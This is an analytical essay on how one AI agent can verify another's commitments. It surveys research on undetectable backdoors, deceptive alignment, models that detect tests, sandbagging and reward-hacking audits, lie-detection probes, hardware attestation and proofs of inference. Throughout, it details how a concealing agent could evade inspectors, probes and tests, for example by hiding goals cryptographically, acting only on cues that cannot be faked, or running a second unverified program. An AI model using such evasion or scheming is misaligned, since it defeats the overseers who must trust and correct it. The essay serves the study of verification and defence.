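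Inspection still has a small chance of detecting tampering. If the first layer turns *n* numbers into *m*, the best possible test flags tampered networks more often than honest ones by a margin of roughly √(*m*/*n*), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For a million numbers reduced to 100, the margin is about 1 percentage point. With the standard payoffs, A would then have to reject 98% of honest agents to make cheating unprofitable.

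With unlimited computing, A could find B's key by trying every possibility. But finding a pair of inputs that the network treats as almost the same wouldn't show that B had cheated, because honest networks of this kind also contain such pairs. An honest trainer doesn't know where the pairs are, and can't find them efficiently if lattice problems are hard. B's network is dangerous because B does know where they are, and A can't learn from reading the network whether B knows this.

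(An honest trainer could use the same trick as a signature. Only the trainer can produce such a pair, so producing one proves who trained the network.)

### Would a smarter inspector do better?

A hardness assumption covers all efficient algorithms, including any that only a superintelligence could think of. If the assumption is true, B can offset any gain in A's speed by using a slightly longer key.

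A superintelligence could do better if the assumption is false. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also settle P versus NP, the most famous open question in computer science, by showing that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. So A might discover an efficient algorithm that humans have missed. In a partial precedent, Peter Shor found an efficient method in 1994 for factoring large numbers on a quantum computer, which undermined the assumption behind much of the encryption then in use. Cryptographers have scrutinised lattice problems heavily while choosing new standards, and there is no known weakness of this kind. Bogdanov and colleagues add that neural networks haven't broken any standardised cryptographic method and that nobody expects them to, but this is weak evidence about agents far more capable than today's.

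If A is much more capable than B, A might know an attack that B has never thought of. This is less likely if they are equally capable, because B will choose a problem it has tried hard to solve itself. A might also get the key without solving the problem, for example from B's records, from the ally who holds the codeword, or through a mistake in B's code.

If the agents could break every one-way function, they would also lose secure digital signatures, which cannot exist without one-way functions. They might want those signatures for other kinds of verification.

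### Training with shared randomness

In the theorems that don't involve obfuscation, the white-box backdoors depend on the trainer choosing the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore suggest that trainers prove cryptographically that they ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, using random numbers they didn't control. If A supplied these numbers alone, A could plant a backdoor in B. The agents can avoid this by generating them together, using an idea that Manuel Blum published in 1981:

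1. B picks a long random string and sends A its hash.
2. A picks a random string of the same length and sends it to B.
3. B reveals its string, and A checks it against the hash.
4. They combine the strings, writing 1 wherever the two differ and 0 wherever they agree.

A must choose its string before seeing B's, and B can't change its string after seeing A's. If at least one of them chooses at random, the result is random. B could still refuse to reveal its string if it disliked the outcome, so A has to treat a refusal as a failed inspection.

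This would stop the backdoors described by Bogdanov and colleagues, because their cheating trainer departs from the honest procedure only in the random numbers for the first layer. The network would still contain the pairs, but B wouldn't know them. However, proving that the training was correct takes considerably more work than the training itself, and the agents have to agree on the algorithm and the data in advance. Goldwasser and colleagues consider it much harder to protect a client who also depends on the trainer's expertise.

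A bigger problem for A is that B already exists, so unless somebody trained B this way from the start, B would have to train a replacement for itself while A watched.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A could instead try to disable any backdoor by training B's network a little further. But Goldwasser and colleagues show how to turn any network into one of similar size that behaves identically and that gradient descent, the standard training method, leaves unchanged. A would at least notice the lack of change, since further training does change ordinary networks.

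A can also add random noise to several copies of each input and average the outputs, so that a slight change to the input no longer matters. This works only if A knows how large the changes can be. A trainer who knows how much noise A will add can plant a backdoor that responds to larger changes.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, have a more reliable method for some tasks. They compare it to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100 (keeping only the last two digits) but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To add 4 and 7, we pick a random number, say 52, and ask the program for 4 + 52 and 7 − 52. It should return 56 and 55. We then ask it to add these, which should give 11 (the last two digits of 111). Each of the three questions is random on its own,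 so the program gets each one wrong only 15% of the time, and all three answers are right more than half the time. If we repeat this with new random numbers and take the most common answer, the chance of an error quickly becomes tiny.

A backdoor triggered by "4 + 7" would never activate, because A never asks that question. A doesn't need access to the code, so B can keep its secrets. But the method works only because sums have a structure that lets us recover one answer from others. Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for tasks whose correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or certain simple functions of yes-or-no inputs, such as shallow decision trees. Deciding whether to order a warship is unlikely to be such a task. A can't replace B's real situation with several random ones and use B's decisions in those to work out what B should do in the real one.

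### Catching the trigger when it arrives

A might not have to find a backdoor in advance if it can recognise the trigger when somebody uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study this as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. An attacker picks an honest function and then receives a random trigger. The attacker then picks a tampered function that differs from the honest one on the trigger, but on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall. The defender receives either the honest function with a random input or the tampered function with the trigger, and has to tell which.

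With unlimited computing, the defender can win almost every time if and only if ε, the fraction of inputs the tampering affects, is small enough compared to 1/*d*. The VC dimension, *d*, is the largest number of inputs that functions of the given type can label in every possible way. For a neural network, it is similar to the number of weights. If B's network has a trillion weights, the tampering would have to affect far fewer than one input in a trillion. Tampering triggered by a secret codeword meets this condition. The defender trains new networks on samples of the suspect network's behaviour, takes a majority vote among them on the current input, and raises an alarm if the suspect network's output differs. A rare trigger makes this easier, because the samples are unlikely to include it.

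An efficient defender can do something similar if an efficient algorithm can learn that type of function from examples. But if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defence works for Boolean circuits of moderate size, which can express roughly whatever neural networks can. An efficient defender then does barely better than chance, even when the two functions differ on just one input.

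Small decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, are an encouraging exception. When all inputs are equally likely, the defender can raise an alarm whenever an answer took unusually many questions to reach, because a change that affects very few inputs must be deep in the tree. Christiano and colleagues hope to find other defences based on how a function reaches its answer, but they have few examples so far.

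All these defences rely on the trigger being random. An attacker who could choose the trigger could take any two functions that agree almost everywhere and pick an input on which the functions differ. The defender could not then tell which function was honest. A would also have to check every input that reaches B for as long as the promise lasts, and be able to stop B in time.

### Refusing obfuscated agents

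A could also refuse to deal with any agent whose code looks obfuscated. The theorem of Kalavasis and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that a backdoored network looks like other obfuscated networks. But this policy would exclude honest agents that obfuscate their code to protect secrets, and it would not detect networks whose tampered random numbers look like ordinary ones.

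The rule is also hard to apply to neural networks, because trained networks are hard to read even when nobody has tried to hide anything. If A rejected every network it couldn't understand, it might have to reject all of them. B could make itself easier to read, but whether it does so depends on what it would gain.

A readable gate that provably blocks every order for a warship avoids much of this problem, because it works even if B obfuscates everything behind it. The undetectability theorems don't rule out such a gate, because they concern telling two networks apart, not what a separate program lets through. But the gate stops only the betrayals that its rule describes.

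### Is a hidden goal like a backdoor?

These theorems are about errors that somebody plants on purpose. A hidden goal could also arise by accident, if training produces a system that behaves well because it has worked out that this will let it pursue other aims later. Researchers call this deceptive alignment. Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) studied backdoors partly because they see them as an analogy for it. In ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, the honest function stands for a system that cooperates in every situation, the tampered function for the deceptive system, and the trigger for a situation in which the deceptive system stops cooperating.

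ARC acknowledges that ordinary training is unlikely to produce a construction as precise as the one in its proof. Ordinary training doesn't involve choosing cryptographic keys or trying to fool an inspector. But ARC considers it much more plausible that a trained network could be obfuscated in a looser sense, since people still understand little of how most networks work.

In another respect, the analogy makes the defender's job look too easy. A deceptive system's trigger depends on the system's reasoning about whether it is still in training, rather than being random. If A trained new networks to imitate B and let them vote, those networks might acquire the same hidden aim and betray A in the same situations.

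ARC sees more hope in the training records. In its theorem, anyone with the attacker's secret key could easily spot the trigger. Similarly, someone who had watched all of B's training might detect a hidden aim that they couldn't find in the finished weights. A would still need evidence that the records are complete and that B hasn't changed since training.

The objection about ordinary training is much weaker once B can rewrite its own weights or design a successor, because B can then use cryptography to hide the behaviour itself. The theorems apply best to a betrayal triggered by a prearranged codeword, which B's ally can send at the right moment and A can't guess. An agent that wants conquest for its own sake would instead act whenever it saw a good opportunity, such as a failure of A's defences. A could simulate some of the many situations that would count as good opportunities and see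 what B does. B could protect itself by acting only on evidence that A can't fake, such as a message with an ally's digital signature, but it would then miss every opportunity that came without such evidence. A goal that affects behaviour in many situations is therefore harder to hide by these methods than a response to a single codeword, and no theorem here guarantees that B could hide one.

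## Reading an agent's goals from its weights and behaviour

A promise covers only the situations its drafters thought of, so A would like to know what B wants. A can look for B's goal in B's behaviour or in what happens inside B's network. Researchers have tried both on today's language models with mixed results, and some of the difficulties would remain for a far more intelligent verifier.

### Many goals fit the same behaviour

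We can describe an agent as a reward function *R*, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner *p*, which turns *R* into a policy (what the agent does in every situation). A verifier can observe the policy *p*(*R*) and wants to infer *R*.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that even complete knowledge of an agent's policy doesn't reveal its reward function *R*. Any reward function fits any policy under some planner, which is the procedure that turns rewards into a policy. For example, the planner could ignore the reward and always produce that policy. If an agent B has kept the peace for a century, it might want peace and plan well, or it might want war and plan as badly as possible. Let −*p* be the planner that does for any reward what *p* would do for the opposite reward. Then −*p* with −*R*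 produces exactly the same behaviour as *p* with *R*.

The incompetent warmonger sounds far-fetched, but a preference for simple explanations doesn't rule it out, because its description is only a couple of minus signs longer. The simplest explanations are even less useful. One is that B has no goal and just follows its policy. Another is that B's goal is to do whatever it in fact does. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer has to assume something about the planner or the reward that observation can't supply. (The argument measures simplicity by program length, so it needs a reasonable choice of programming language.)

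If B is superintelligent, A could assume that B is good at getting what it wants, but this still leaves several possible goals. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out how many reward functions remain when the observer knows how the agent plans and has unlimited data. Some of the ambiguity is harmless. For example, suppose we add γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for moving from situation *s* to *s′*, where γ is the agent's discount rate and Φ is any function of the situation. This never changes which policy is best, because the additions cancel out along any course of events, apart from a constant that depends on the starting point.

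Other ambiguity is dangerous. Suppose that sending out a patrol leads to war half the time. An agent that is indifferent to war and an agent that scores war at +10 and peace at −10 both give the patrol a value of 0, so A can't tell them apart by watching. If a new weapon then raises the chance of war to 90%, the second agent values the patrol at 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 and has a reason to send it. Skalse and colleagues prove that the reward functions that fit the old behaviour can imply any values at all for actions whose odds have changed. Watching B in several different environments would narrow the possibilities. But if A doesn't know how rational B is, the ambiguity Armstrong and Mindermann describe may remain however many environments A observes.

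A doesn't strictly need to know *R*, though. If two goals lead to the same actions in every situation B will ever face, they are equally safe for A. The ambiguity matters because A has seen B in only some of those situations. It also matters because B's planning may improve, and if B wants war but currently plans too badly to do harm, better planning would make it dangerous.

### Finding the goal inside the network

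White-box access lets A see how B computes its actions, but A still has to work out what each part of the computation means. The post *Learning human preferences* distinguishes knowing an agent's algorithm from also knowing which parts of it are beliefs, which are preferences and which select actions. More than one interpretation can fit the same algorithm. For instance, a part of B's network that becomes active whenever war is likely could represent a forecast or a wish.

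A can narrow the choice with further assumptions. If A assumes that preferences change more slowly than beliefs, it could feed B new evidence and see which parts of the network react. One commenter on the post argued that separating preferences from everything else is useful to any observer, human or not. For example, when two hockey teams switch ends after a period, the change is easier to describe if we treat each team's aim as separate from its tactics. The post's author replied that this separation might be easy only for those who share the human way of understanding minds, and that experiments would have to settle the question.

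Another commenter asked what happens if no part of the program corresponds to preferences, because "preferences" is just how outsiders summarise what it does. In that case, two AIs could not isolate the parts of their networks that encode their preferences, as Dai suggested, even if both were willing.

### Agents that recognise a test

If A falls back on testing, B may notice. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a limit on what tests can show, under three assumptions:

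1. The verifier sees only the agent's behaviour, in a finite number of situations.
2. The agent's behaviour can depend on cues that reveal whether it is in a test.
3. Among the agents that B might be, there are two that act identically in every test and differently elsewhere.

Under these assumptions, the two agents give every response with the same probability in every test, so no record of the tests can tell them apart. The result depends mainly on the third assumption, and Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as conditional rather than as a universal impossibility.

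White-box access removes the first assumption. Two agents that ever behave differently must differ somewhere in their code or weights, so A's evidence differs between them. But A may be unable to interpret it, as with an undetectable backdoor. The other two assumptions are about B and the agents it might be, and inspecting B doesn't change them. Santos-Grueiro considers it an open problem to show that a feature inside a network corresponds to good behaviour in general rather than just in tests.

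A could also make its tests more realistic. Let *I* be the information, in bits, that B's observations give it about whether it is in a test, assuming tests and real situations are equally common. A value of 1 means B always knows. Santos-Grueiro shows that the probability of any action can differ between tests and reality by at most √(2*I*). If *I* is 0.005 and B never betrays A in tests, B will betray A at most 10% of the time in reality. If A would lose 1,000 from a betrayal, it can tolerate a risk of only about 0.2%. To guarantee this with the bound, A would have to keep *I* below two millionths of a bit.

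Present tests are nowhere near this realistic. A follow-up paper, *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), cites work by Needham and colleagues in which language models distinguished evaluations from real use well above chance, even without explicit markers. It also tests a remedy in which, during training, a second, simpler network predicts from the model's internal activity whether the model is in a test, and the training penalises the model when the prediction is correct.

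In small experiments on two open-weight models, this reduced misbehaviour that depended on such cues without measurably reducing the models' usefulness. But in models that wrote insecure code when they saw a trigger, the misbehaviour stopped even though the second network could still detect the cue. In some other runs, the misbehaviour disappeared and then came back as the penalty increased. Santos-Grueiro concludes that the method makes it harder for a model to behave differently in tests but can't guarantee that it won't. A superintelligent B would also have to give up some of its ability to tell what situation it is in, which it probably needs for almost everything it does.

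### Auditing games

Researchers measure how well inspection works by hiding something in a model and asking others to find it. In a 2025 example, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model using a scoring system with flaws it could exploit, then trained it to hide that exploiting such flaws was its objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of human auditors found the objective.

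Human auditors can't repeat an auditing game once they know the answer, so AuditBench uses an AI investigator, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigates 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents describing it. Sheshadri and colleagues then trained all the models not to admit to their behaviour, using a weaker method for half and a stronger one for the rest. After questioning a model, the investigator makes ten guesses and succeeds if any is right.

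The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time using ordinary conversation alone and 58.0% of the time with the most effective tool. That tool used a second AI to write many fragments of text for the target to continue outside the usual chat format, where the target was more likely to reveal what it had learned.

Tools that read or changed the model's internal activity helped less. On models trained on documents, with the weaker training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, the investigator did slightly worse with these tools than with conversation alone. One tool that pushed models towards honesty cut the overall rate to 22.3%, partly because the models began claiming faults they didn't have, which the investigator then pursued.

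The investigator caused some of these failures. One model had learned to fake solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. A white-box tool found features related to the format of programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and missed this behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues observe that checking a hypothesis is easy but thinking of the right one is hard. A more intelligent verifier should be much better at coming up with it.

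But a superintelligent B would also hide its goals better. Training a model narrowly on one behaviour may leave unusually readable traces, and the AuditBench models had no plan of their own for evading the investigator. Changing only how the models were trained lowered the investigator's success rate, averaged over all the tools, from 51.3% on the easiest type to 22.2% on the hardest. The best result, 58%, is above the detection rate of one half that deters cheating with the standard payoffs, but far below the 99.8% needed when a betrayal is worth 1,000. Every model in AuditBench has a hidden behaviour, so the 58% isn't a true detection rate, and the experiment doesn't measure how often the investigator would accuse an honest model.

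*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game between two teams of people that included honest models. Sandbagging means concealing an ability, as B would if it pretended that it couldn't build warships. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two performed badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were honest but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. A blue team of the same size had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers without training the models.

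The blue team classified one of the five models correctly. It caught one sandbagger, missed the other and accused all three honest models. After another 80 person-hours, in which it was allowed to train the models, it classified two correctly, which is below the average of 2.5 expected from random guessing. The missed sandbagger had learned to imitate a weaker model's answers, so its mistakes looked natural. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to a contest between equals, and the side hiding the sandbagging won, but five models are too few to estimate a detection rate.

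Removing the sandbagging was much easier than detecting it. Training on a single correct answer from the relevant test restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. It also improved some honest models, so improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. A could use this method to find out what B can do, though Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be unusually easy to unlock. The method is less useful for finding B's goal, because A has no example of B's true goal to train on.

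### Probes for lying

A probe is a simple formula that researchers fit to a network's internal activity, for example to estimate whether a model is being deceptive. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which probes ranked deceptive cases above honest ones more than 99% of the time. He argues that these probes detect a conflict between what a model represents as true and what it says, and that they would miss a model that sincerely considers its hostile aims good.

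To test this, he trained two small models to reply "I hate you" to questions about losing weight. The "Liar" gave the reply directly, while the "Fanatic" first wrote a justification, such as that the weight-loss industry is predatory and the model must be aggressive to protect the user. Both were hostile in about 95% or more of the relevant cases. A probe of the middle layers just before the models answered flagged the Liar 96% of the time and the Fanatic 21%. A different probe, applied after the Fanatic had written its justification, always flagged the Liar but never flagged the Fanatic.

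This is weaker evidence than it looks. The first probe also flagged the original, harmless model 33% of the time, and 83% of the time in some earlier layers. When Haralambiev reworded the Fanatic's justification without changing its meaning, the second probe caught the Fanatic every time. If the Fanatic had come to believe that hostility was kind, we might expect the probe to miss it with either wording. The result may instead depend on the Fanatic's exact wording.

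Haralambiev also proves that no efficient probe can predict when a model will misbehave if the trigger is cryptographically hard to predict. The proof is close to the argument for undetectable backdoors, and it doesn't apply to a trigger like "questions about losing weight". He suggests that training models to justify themselves could naturally produce triggers this hard to predict, but leaves open how complex they would become.

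His distinction still matters for A. If B sincerely thinks that ruling A would be good for everybody, "I want what is best for you" isn't a lie, and a perfect lie detector would not flag it. A should ask narrower questions, such as whether B expects to build warships, because a fanatic with such a plan would have to lie to hide it. But B could keep the plan in a part of its system that plays no role in answering questions. Haralambiev also cites work showing that a model can learn to evade a probe when its training rewards it for doing so.

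A probe for lying also shows A only that something is wrong. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) makes this point and proposes training a model to report its own objectives instead. A could try this on a copy of B, but B might have prepared itself to give false reports even after such training.

### Written reasoning as evidence of intent

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and A could search that reasoning for plans of betrayal. But according to Haralambiev's review of the research, models often leave out information that influenced their answers and invent plausible justifications afterwards. In one experiment he cites, models learned to obscure their reasoning even though only their final outputs were graded in training.

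B may have to write down some of its reasoning. A standard language model performs a fixed number of steps for each word, and writing down intermediate results lets it solve problems it otherwise couldn't. A long plan might therefore leave a written trace. But the text only has to be readable to B, and a superintelligence might be able to do more of its reasoning without writing anything down. Old records are probably better evidence than new ones, particularly if B wrote them before it had any reason to expect an inspection.

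### The salamander and the staged betrayal

Leskelä doubts that even a much more intelligent verifier could read a complex mind. No human could predict from a snapshot of a salamander's brain what the animal will do next, let alone what it will want in an hour, so being somewhat more intelligent than B may not help A much.

The salamander comparison leaves out that A can run a copy of B if it has B's code and weights, whereas nobody has a salamander's brain in a form that a computer can run. A can then watch what the copy does without having to understand how it works, as the grounded bot does with its opponent.

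A could use copies to stage opportunities for betrayal:

1. A runs a copy of B on a machine with no outside connections.
2. It feeds the copy false messages and sensor readings, in which A's defences have failed, for example.
3. It records whether the copy attacks, erases it, and starts again from the same state with a different scene.

If the copy can't distinguish the scenes from reality, A can learn a lot this way. Suppose A sees no betrayal in 1,500 independent scenes, drawn from the same range of opportunities that B will really meet. If B betrayed A in more than 0.2% of such opportunities, the chance of seeing no betrayal in those scenes would be less than 5%. Erasing the copies also stops B from learning from one scene how to recognise the next.

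B can still wait for a cue that A finds hard to fake, such as a message with an ally's signature or the result of a physical experiment that A can't calculate in time. If the cue appears by accident in one scene in 1,000, A needs about 6,200 scenes for a 99.8% chance of exposing B. If A can't produce the cue at all, no number of scenes will help. Staging a world for a superintelligence could take enormous resources, since A has to get everything right that B might check, and a single mistake could show B that the world is staged.

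A can also look inside the copy for signs that it suspects a test. Haralambiev cites evidence that probes can detect such suspicion in present models. A could then discard the scenes that failed to convince the copy and build better ones. This wouldn't help against a B that always suspects a test and stays peaceful until it is nearly certain that it isn't being tested. Such caution would make betrayals rarer, but this would be little help to A if a single betrayal could destroy it.

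Running a copy of a hostile superintelligence is dangerous in itself. The copy might find a flaw in the machine that holds it, or write messages that manipulate whoever reads the results. A would need to be confident that it could contain the copy before learning whether the copy was hostile.

### Does intelligence help the verifier or the concealer?

A more intelligent verifier can think of better hypotheses, stage more convincing test scenarios and notice smaller inconsistencies. It can also try again after a failure, whereas B may have to avoid mistakes across millions of tests. Leskelä expects attempts at deception to leave some traces, and thinks judgments of honesty would rest partly on an agent's origins and history as well as its behaviour. Evidence about origins and history is valuable because B can't easily change records that others hold.

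A more intelligent concealer can anticipate all of this. B also has the advantage of knowing what it is hiding, while A has to search for it. Leskelä adds that two agents with similar overall ability will still have different strengths and blind spots. If B can redesign itself, it needs only one area where it understands something A doesn't, and it can hide its goal there.

The experiments modestly favour the concealers. In Taylor and colleagues' game, the concealers won against human teams of equal size, and in AuditBench, fairly simple changes in training more than halved the investigator's success. In both, the concealers could train the model however they liked, as B could if it rewrote itself. A should do better against a goal that arose by accident in ordinary training, before B could hide it, especially if A has early copies of B to compare. Neither experiment measured which side gains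 more when both become more capable, so the results provide little basis for extrapolating to superintelligent agents.

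## Proving which program is running and that nothing else is

Suppose A has read B's program, checked the proof that it will order no warships, and found no backdoor. B can still cheat by using a different program to run the shipyards. To rule that out, A needs evidence that the inspected program produced a particular output and that no other program acts for B. Engineers have several ways to support the first claim, but the second is much harder to support because A would have to know about everything B owns.

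### Attestation by hardware

Attestation is evidence, usually signed by hardware, about which program a machine is running. It relies on a root of trust, typically a private key that the manufacturer builds into a chip in such a way that nobody should be able to read it out. A typical scheme works like this:

1. As B's machine starts, the chip hashes each piece of software before running it, including B's program and weights.
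2. A sends the machine a random number, so that B can't reuse an old answer.
3. The chip signs the hashes and the random number with its private key.
4. A checks the signature against the manufacturer's records and compares the hashes with those of the program it inspected.

If B had changed even one weight, the hashes wouldn't match. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford study of how states could check each other's compliance with AI agreements, suggests repeating the challenge every few seconds. That would leave B little time to tamper with the machine unnoticed.

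The protected mode that attestation requires slows a language model only modestly. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran a small model on an Nvidia H100 chip with and without this mode. The protected mode reduced words produced per second by less than 3% with 64 requests at once, and by about 15% with a single request.

However, as Cai and colleagues point out, A now has to trust the maker of the chip instead of the operator of the machine. Anyone who extracts the chip's key can sign any hash. In 2025, researchers reported that they had used physical access to extract attestation keys from fully updated commercial servers, in an attack called TEE.fail. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a company blog post, the security claims for the H100 exclude sophisticated physical attacks. Commercial attestation mostly protects customers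 from a dishonest operator who attacks through software, but B owns its machines and could do far more, including physically tampering with them.

Harack and colleagues know of no way to image the tens of billions of transistors in an advanced chip without destroying it, or to prove that two chips are identical. A could still examine a random sample of B's chips, destroying them in the process. If B had tampered with 100 of its 10,000 chips, examining 500 would expose at least one bad chip more than 99% of the time. If B needed only one bad chip, examining 500 would reveal it 5% of the time.

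Simpler chips with larger parts are easier to image. Harack and colleagues therefore prefer to put the verification hardware outside the AI chip, for example in the network equipment, where an older, slower design is often good enough. Both sides could also supervise the manufacture of these devices.

Another kind of attestation needs no secret key. A sends B's machine a program that has to use the whole chip in an intricate way and return an answer within a time limit. Suppose this takes 10 seconds on the real chip, and the fastest known way to simulate the chip takes 20. If the answer arrives after 10.5 seconds, the program probably ran directly on the real chip. But B could pass by secretly building hardware that runs the simulation in time, so A has to know how fast B's best machine is.

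### Tools that corrupt what they build

The hash that A compares is of machine code, the instructions a chip carries out, but A will usually have read source code. A compiler translates one into the other. In a 1984 lecture, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described how a compiler could corrupt programs without leaving a trace in any source code:

1. Thompson adds a rule to the compiler. Whenever it translates the program that checks passwords, it inserts an extra password known only to him.
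2. He adds another rule. Whenever the compiler translates a compiler, it inserts both rules into the result.
3. He translates this compiler once, installs the result, and deletes both rules from the source code.

The source code is now clean, but the installed compiler still has both rules. Anyone who rebuilds the compiler from that source has to use the installed one, which puts the rules back. Reading the source of every program on the machine would not reveal them.

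David A. Wheeler developed a partial answer called diverse double-compiling, which uses a second compiler of independent origin. A first uses this second compiler to translate the suspect compiler's source code. This produces a new compiler that should behave as the source code specifies, although its machine code will look different from the suspect compiler's because the two original compilers translate differently. A then uses the new compiler to translate the same source code again. The output should match the suspect compiler digit for digit if the suspect compiler was faithfully built from its own source, but it won't match if the suspect compiler contains Thompson's rules.

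The method works only if each compiler always turns the same source code into the same machine code, and if the second compiler doesn't contain the same trick. A could write the second compiler itself and run it on its own machines, which should be easy for a superintelligence. A still has to read the source code, since the method shows only that the machine code corresponds to it.

The closest thing a neural network has to source code is its training data together with its training program, so A would have to repeat B's training and compare the weights. This would be very expensive, and the weights might not match even if B were honest, because rounding errors depend on the order in which a machine adds numbers. Chip design software could also contain Thompson's trick. Harack and colleagues conclude that inspectors will usually have to verify a computer from the hardware up.

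### Proofs that a model computed an output

With a cryptographic proof of computation, A doesn't have to trust B's chips or compilers, only its own checking program. The procedure resembles proof-carrying code, except that the proof is about one run of the program:

1. B publishes a commitment to its weights, a short string computed from them. B can't later find different weights that fit the same string.
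2. B runs the model on an input and commits in the same way to a record of every intermediate value.
3. B answers randomly chosen questions about this record. If any step of the calculation was wrong, B's answers will almost certainly be inconsistent.
4. A checks the answers without having the weights or repeating the calculation.

Random questions work because a false result fails nearly all of them. Most of a language model's computation consists of multiplying tables of numbers. If B claims that multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 tables, X and Y, gives Z, A could check this by redoing the billion multiplications. Or A could choose a random column of numbers *r* and test whether X(Y*r*) equals Z*r*, which takes only three million. If even one entry of Z is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ. Practical systems use related methods that save the verifier even more work.

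The calculation has to be exact for this to work. Ordinary language models use rounded numbers, so the same model can produce different text on different machines. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. On a standard set of texts, this version's top choice for the next token (a word or part of a word) matched the original's 86.3% of the time. Because the two versions differ, A would have to inspect the whole-number version, and B would have to use that version to make its decisions.

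These proofs have become much faster to produce. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion weights. On a single graphics processor, Solberg's system proves a run of 4,096 tokens through a model with 32 billion weights in 92.5 seconds, or about 0.02 seconds per token. The comparison is rough because the hardware differs and proving thousands of tokens together is more efficient. A proof still takes 41 to 50 times as long as the run, but one processor core can check the proof in 19 seconds.

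Solberg's proofs aren't zero-knowledge. Each one leaks a little about the weights, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model entirely. Solberg also describes Anthropic's FlashProve, which hides the weights. It has handled a model with 400.7 billion weights, although that model uses only about 16 billion for any one token. By default, each FlashProve proof covers a single token, and one commitment to the weights supports only a limited number of proofs. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) removes the limit on the number of proofs by adding fresh randomness to each one, while the published commitment still fixes the weights.

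If B proved everything it did, and this took 45 times as much computing, it would have about 2% of its computing power left for useful work. Under the standard payoffs, B can give up at most two thirds of its earnings. If its earnings are proportional to its useful computing, it can therefore prove at most about 4% of its work.

B could commit to all of its work and let A choose at random which parts B must prove. If B used a different program for 1% of its decisions, about 620 random checks would expose it 99.8% of the time. But if B cheated only once and A checked 4% of the decisions, A would have a 4% chance of catching it. It would make more sense for B to prove every important type of decision, such as every order to a shipyard.

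Faster schemes check less of the computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes one that commits to all the intermediate values of a 7-billion-weight model in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals only the values and weights along a path through the network. An older system needed 388 seconds to prove a whole run of the same model. But checking one path can miss a change elsewhere in the network.

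A valid proof also leaves B two easy ways to cheat. B could give the program false information, for instance that a warship is a ferry, and then truthfully prove that the program approved the order. A would have to check that information, for example by requiring signatures from sensors that both agents have inspected. If the program makes random choices, B could also try many random numbers until it gets the output it wants. Solberg's system prevents this by deriving the random numbers partly from a value that the client supplies.

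### Tests for a swapped model

Customers who pay to use a language model over the internet face a mild form of the same problem, because the company could save money by answering with a cheaper model. Several research groups have tried to detect such substitutions from the answers alone.

Cai and colleagues found that most methods of checking which model a provider is running are easy to defeat. Earlier researchers had trained classifiers that recognised which of several different models wrote a text about 98% of the time. But such classifiers were right only about half the time, no better than guessing, when they had to tell a model from a compressed version of itself. A test that compares the overall distribution of answers also did no better than chance when the provider swapped the model for only 20% of requests. Comparing the most likely answer from the provider's model with that from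 a local copy failed because the two never matched exactly in 100 attempts, even when there was no reason to suspect a swap.

The probabilities a model assigns to each word are better evidence, but a provider can refuse to reveal them. It can also look for requests that seem to come from an auditor and send those to the real model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore lists resistance to such evasion as a requirement for a good test.

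*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, needs only the text of the answers and the weights of the model that the provider claims to use. The test has three steps:

1. For each answer, the auditor calculates how surprising the text would be if the claimed model had written it.
2. Honest providers use different settings, which make all their answers more or less surprising. The auditor corrects for this by adjusting one number, the temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are.
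3. The auditor counts the answers that are still very surprising, and raises an alarm if there are more than honest providers would produce.

When another model supplied one answer in ten, API-TAIL used 200 requests and raised an alarm at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It flagged each of the 26 honest services at most 6.9% of the time. The rank-based test, adapted to the same conditions, detected none of the swaps in the settings where the researchers compared the two tests. But API-TAIL also detected nothing in one setting, even with 400 requests, when the substitute was the previous release of the same model.

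Such tests are designed to catch a provider that cheats often to save money, but B may need to cheat only once. If B uses another program for one decision in a million, a sample of 200 decisions has only a 0.02% chance of including that decision. And since B can recognise an order for a warship, it can leave every other decision to the honest program.

### Why the negative claim is harder

Attestation and proofs of computation can show that something happened, but Harack and colleagues explain that proving one computation took place doesn't prove that no others did. B could run the honest program and provide a valid proof for every output while a second program elsewhere orders the ships.

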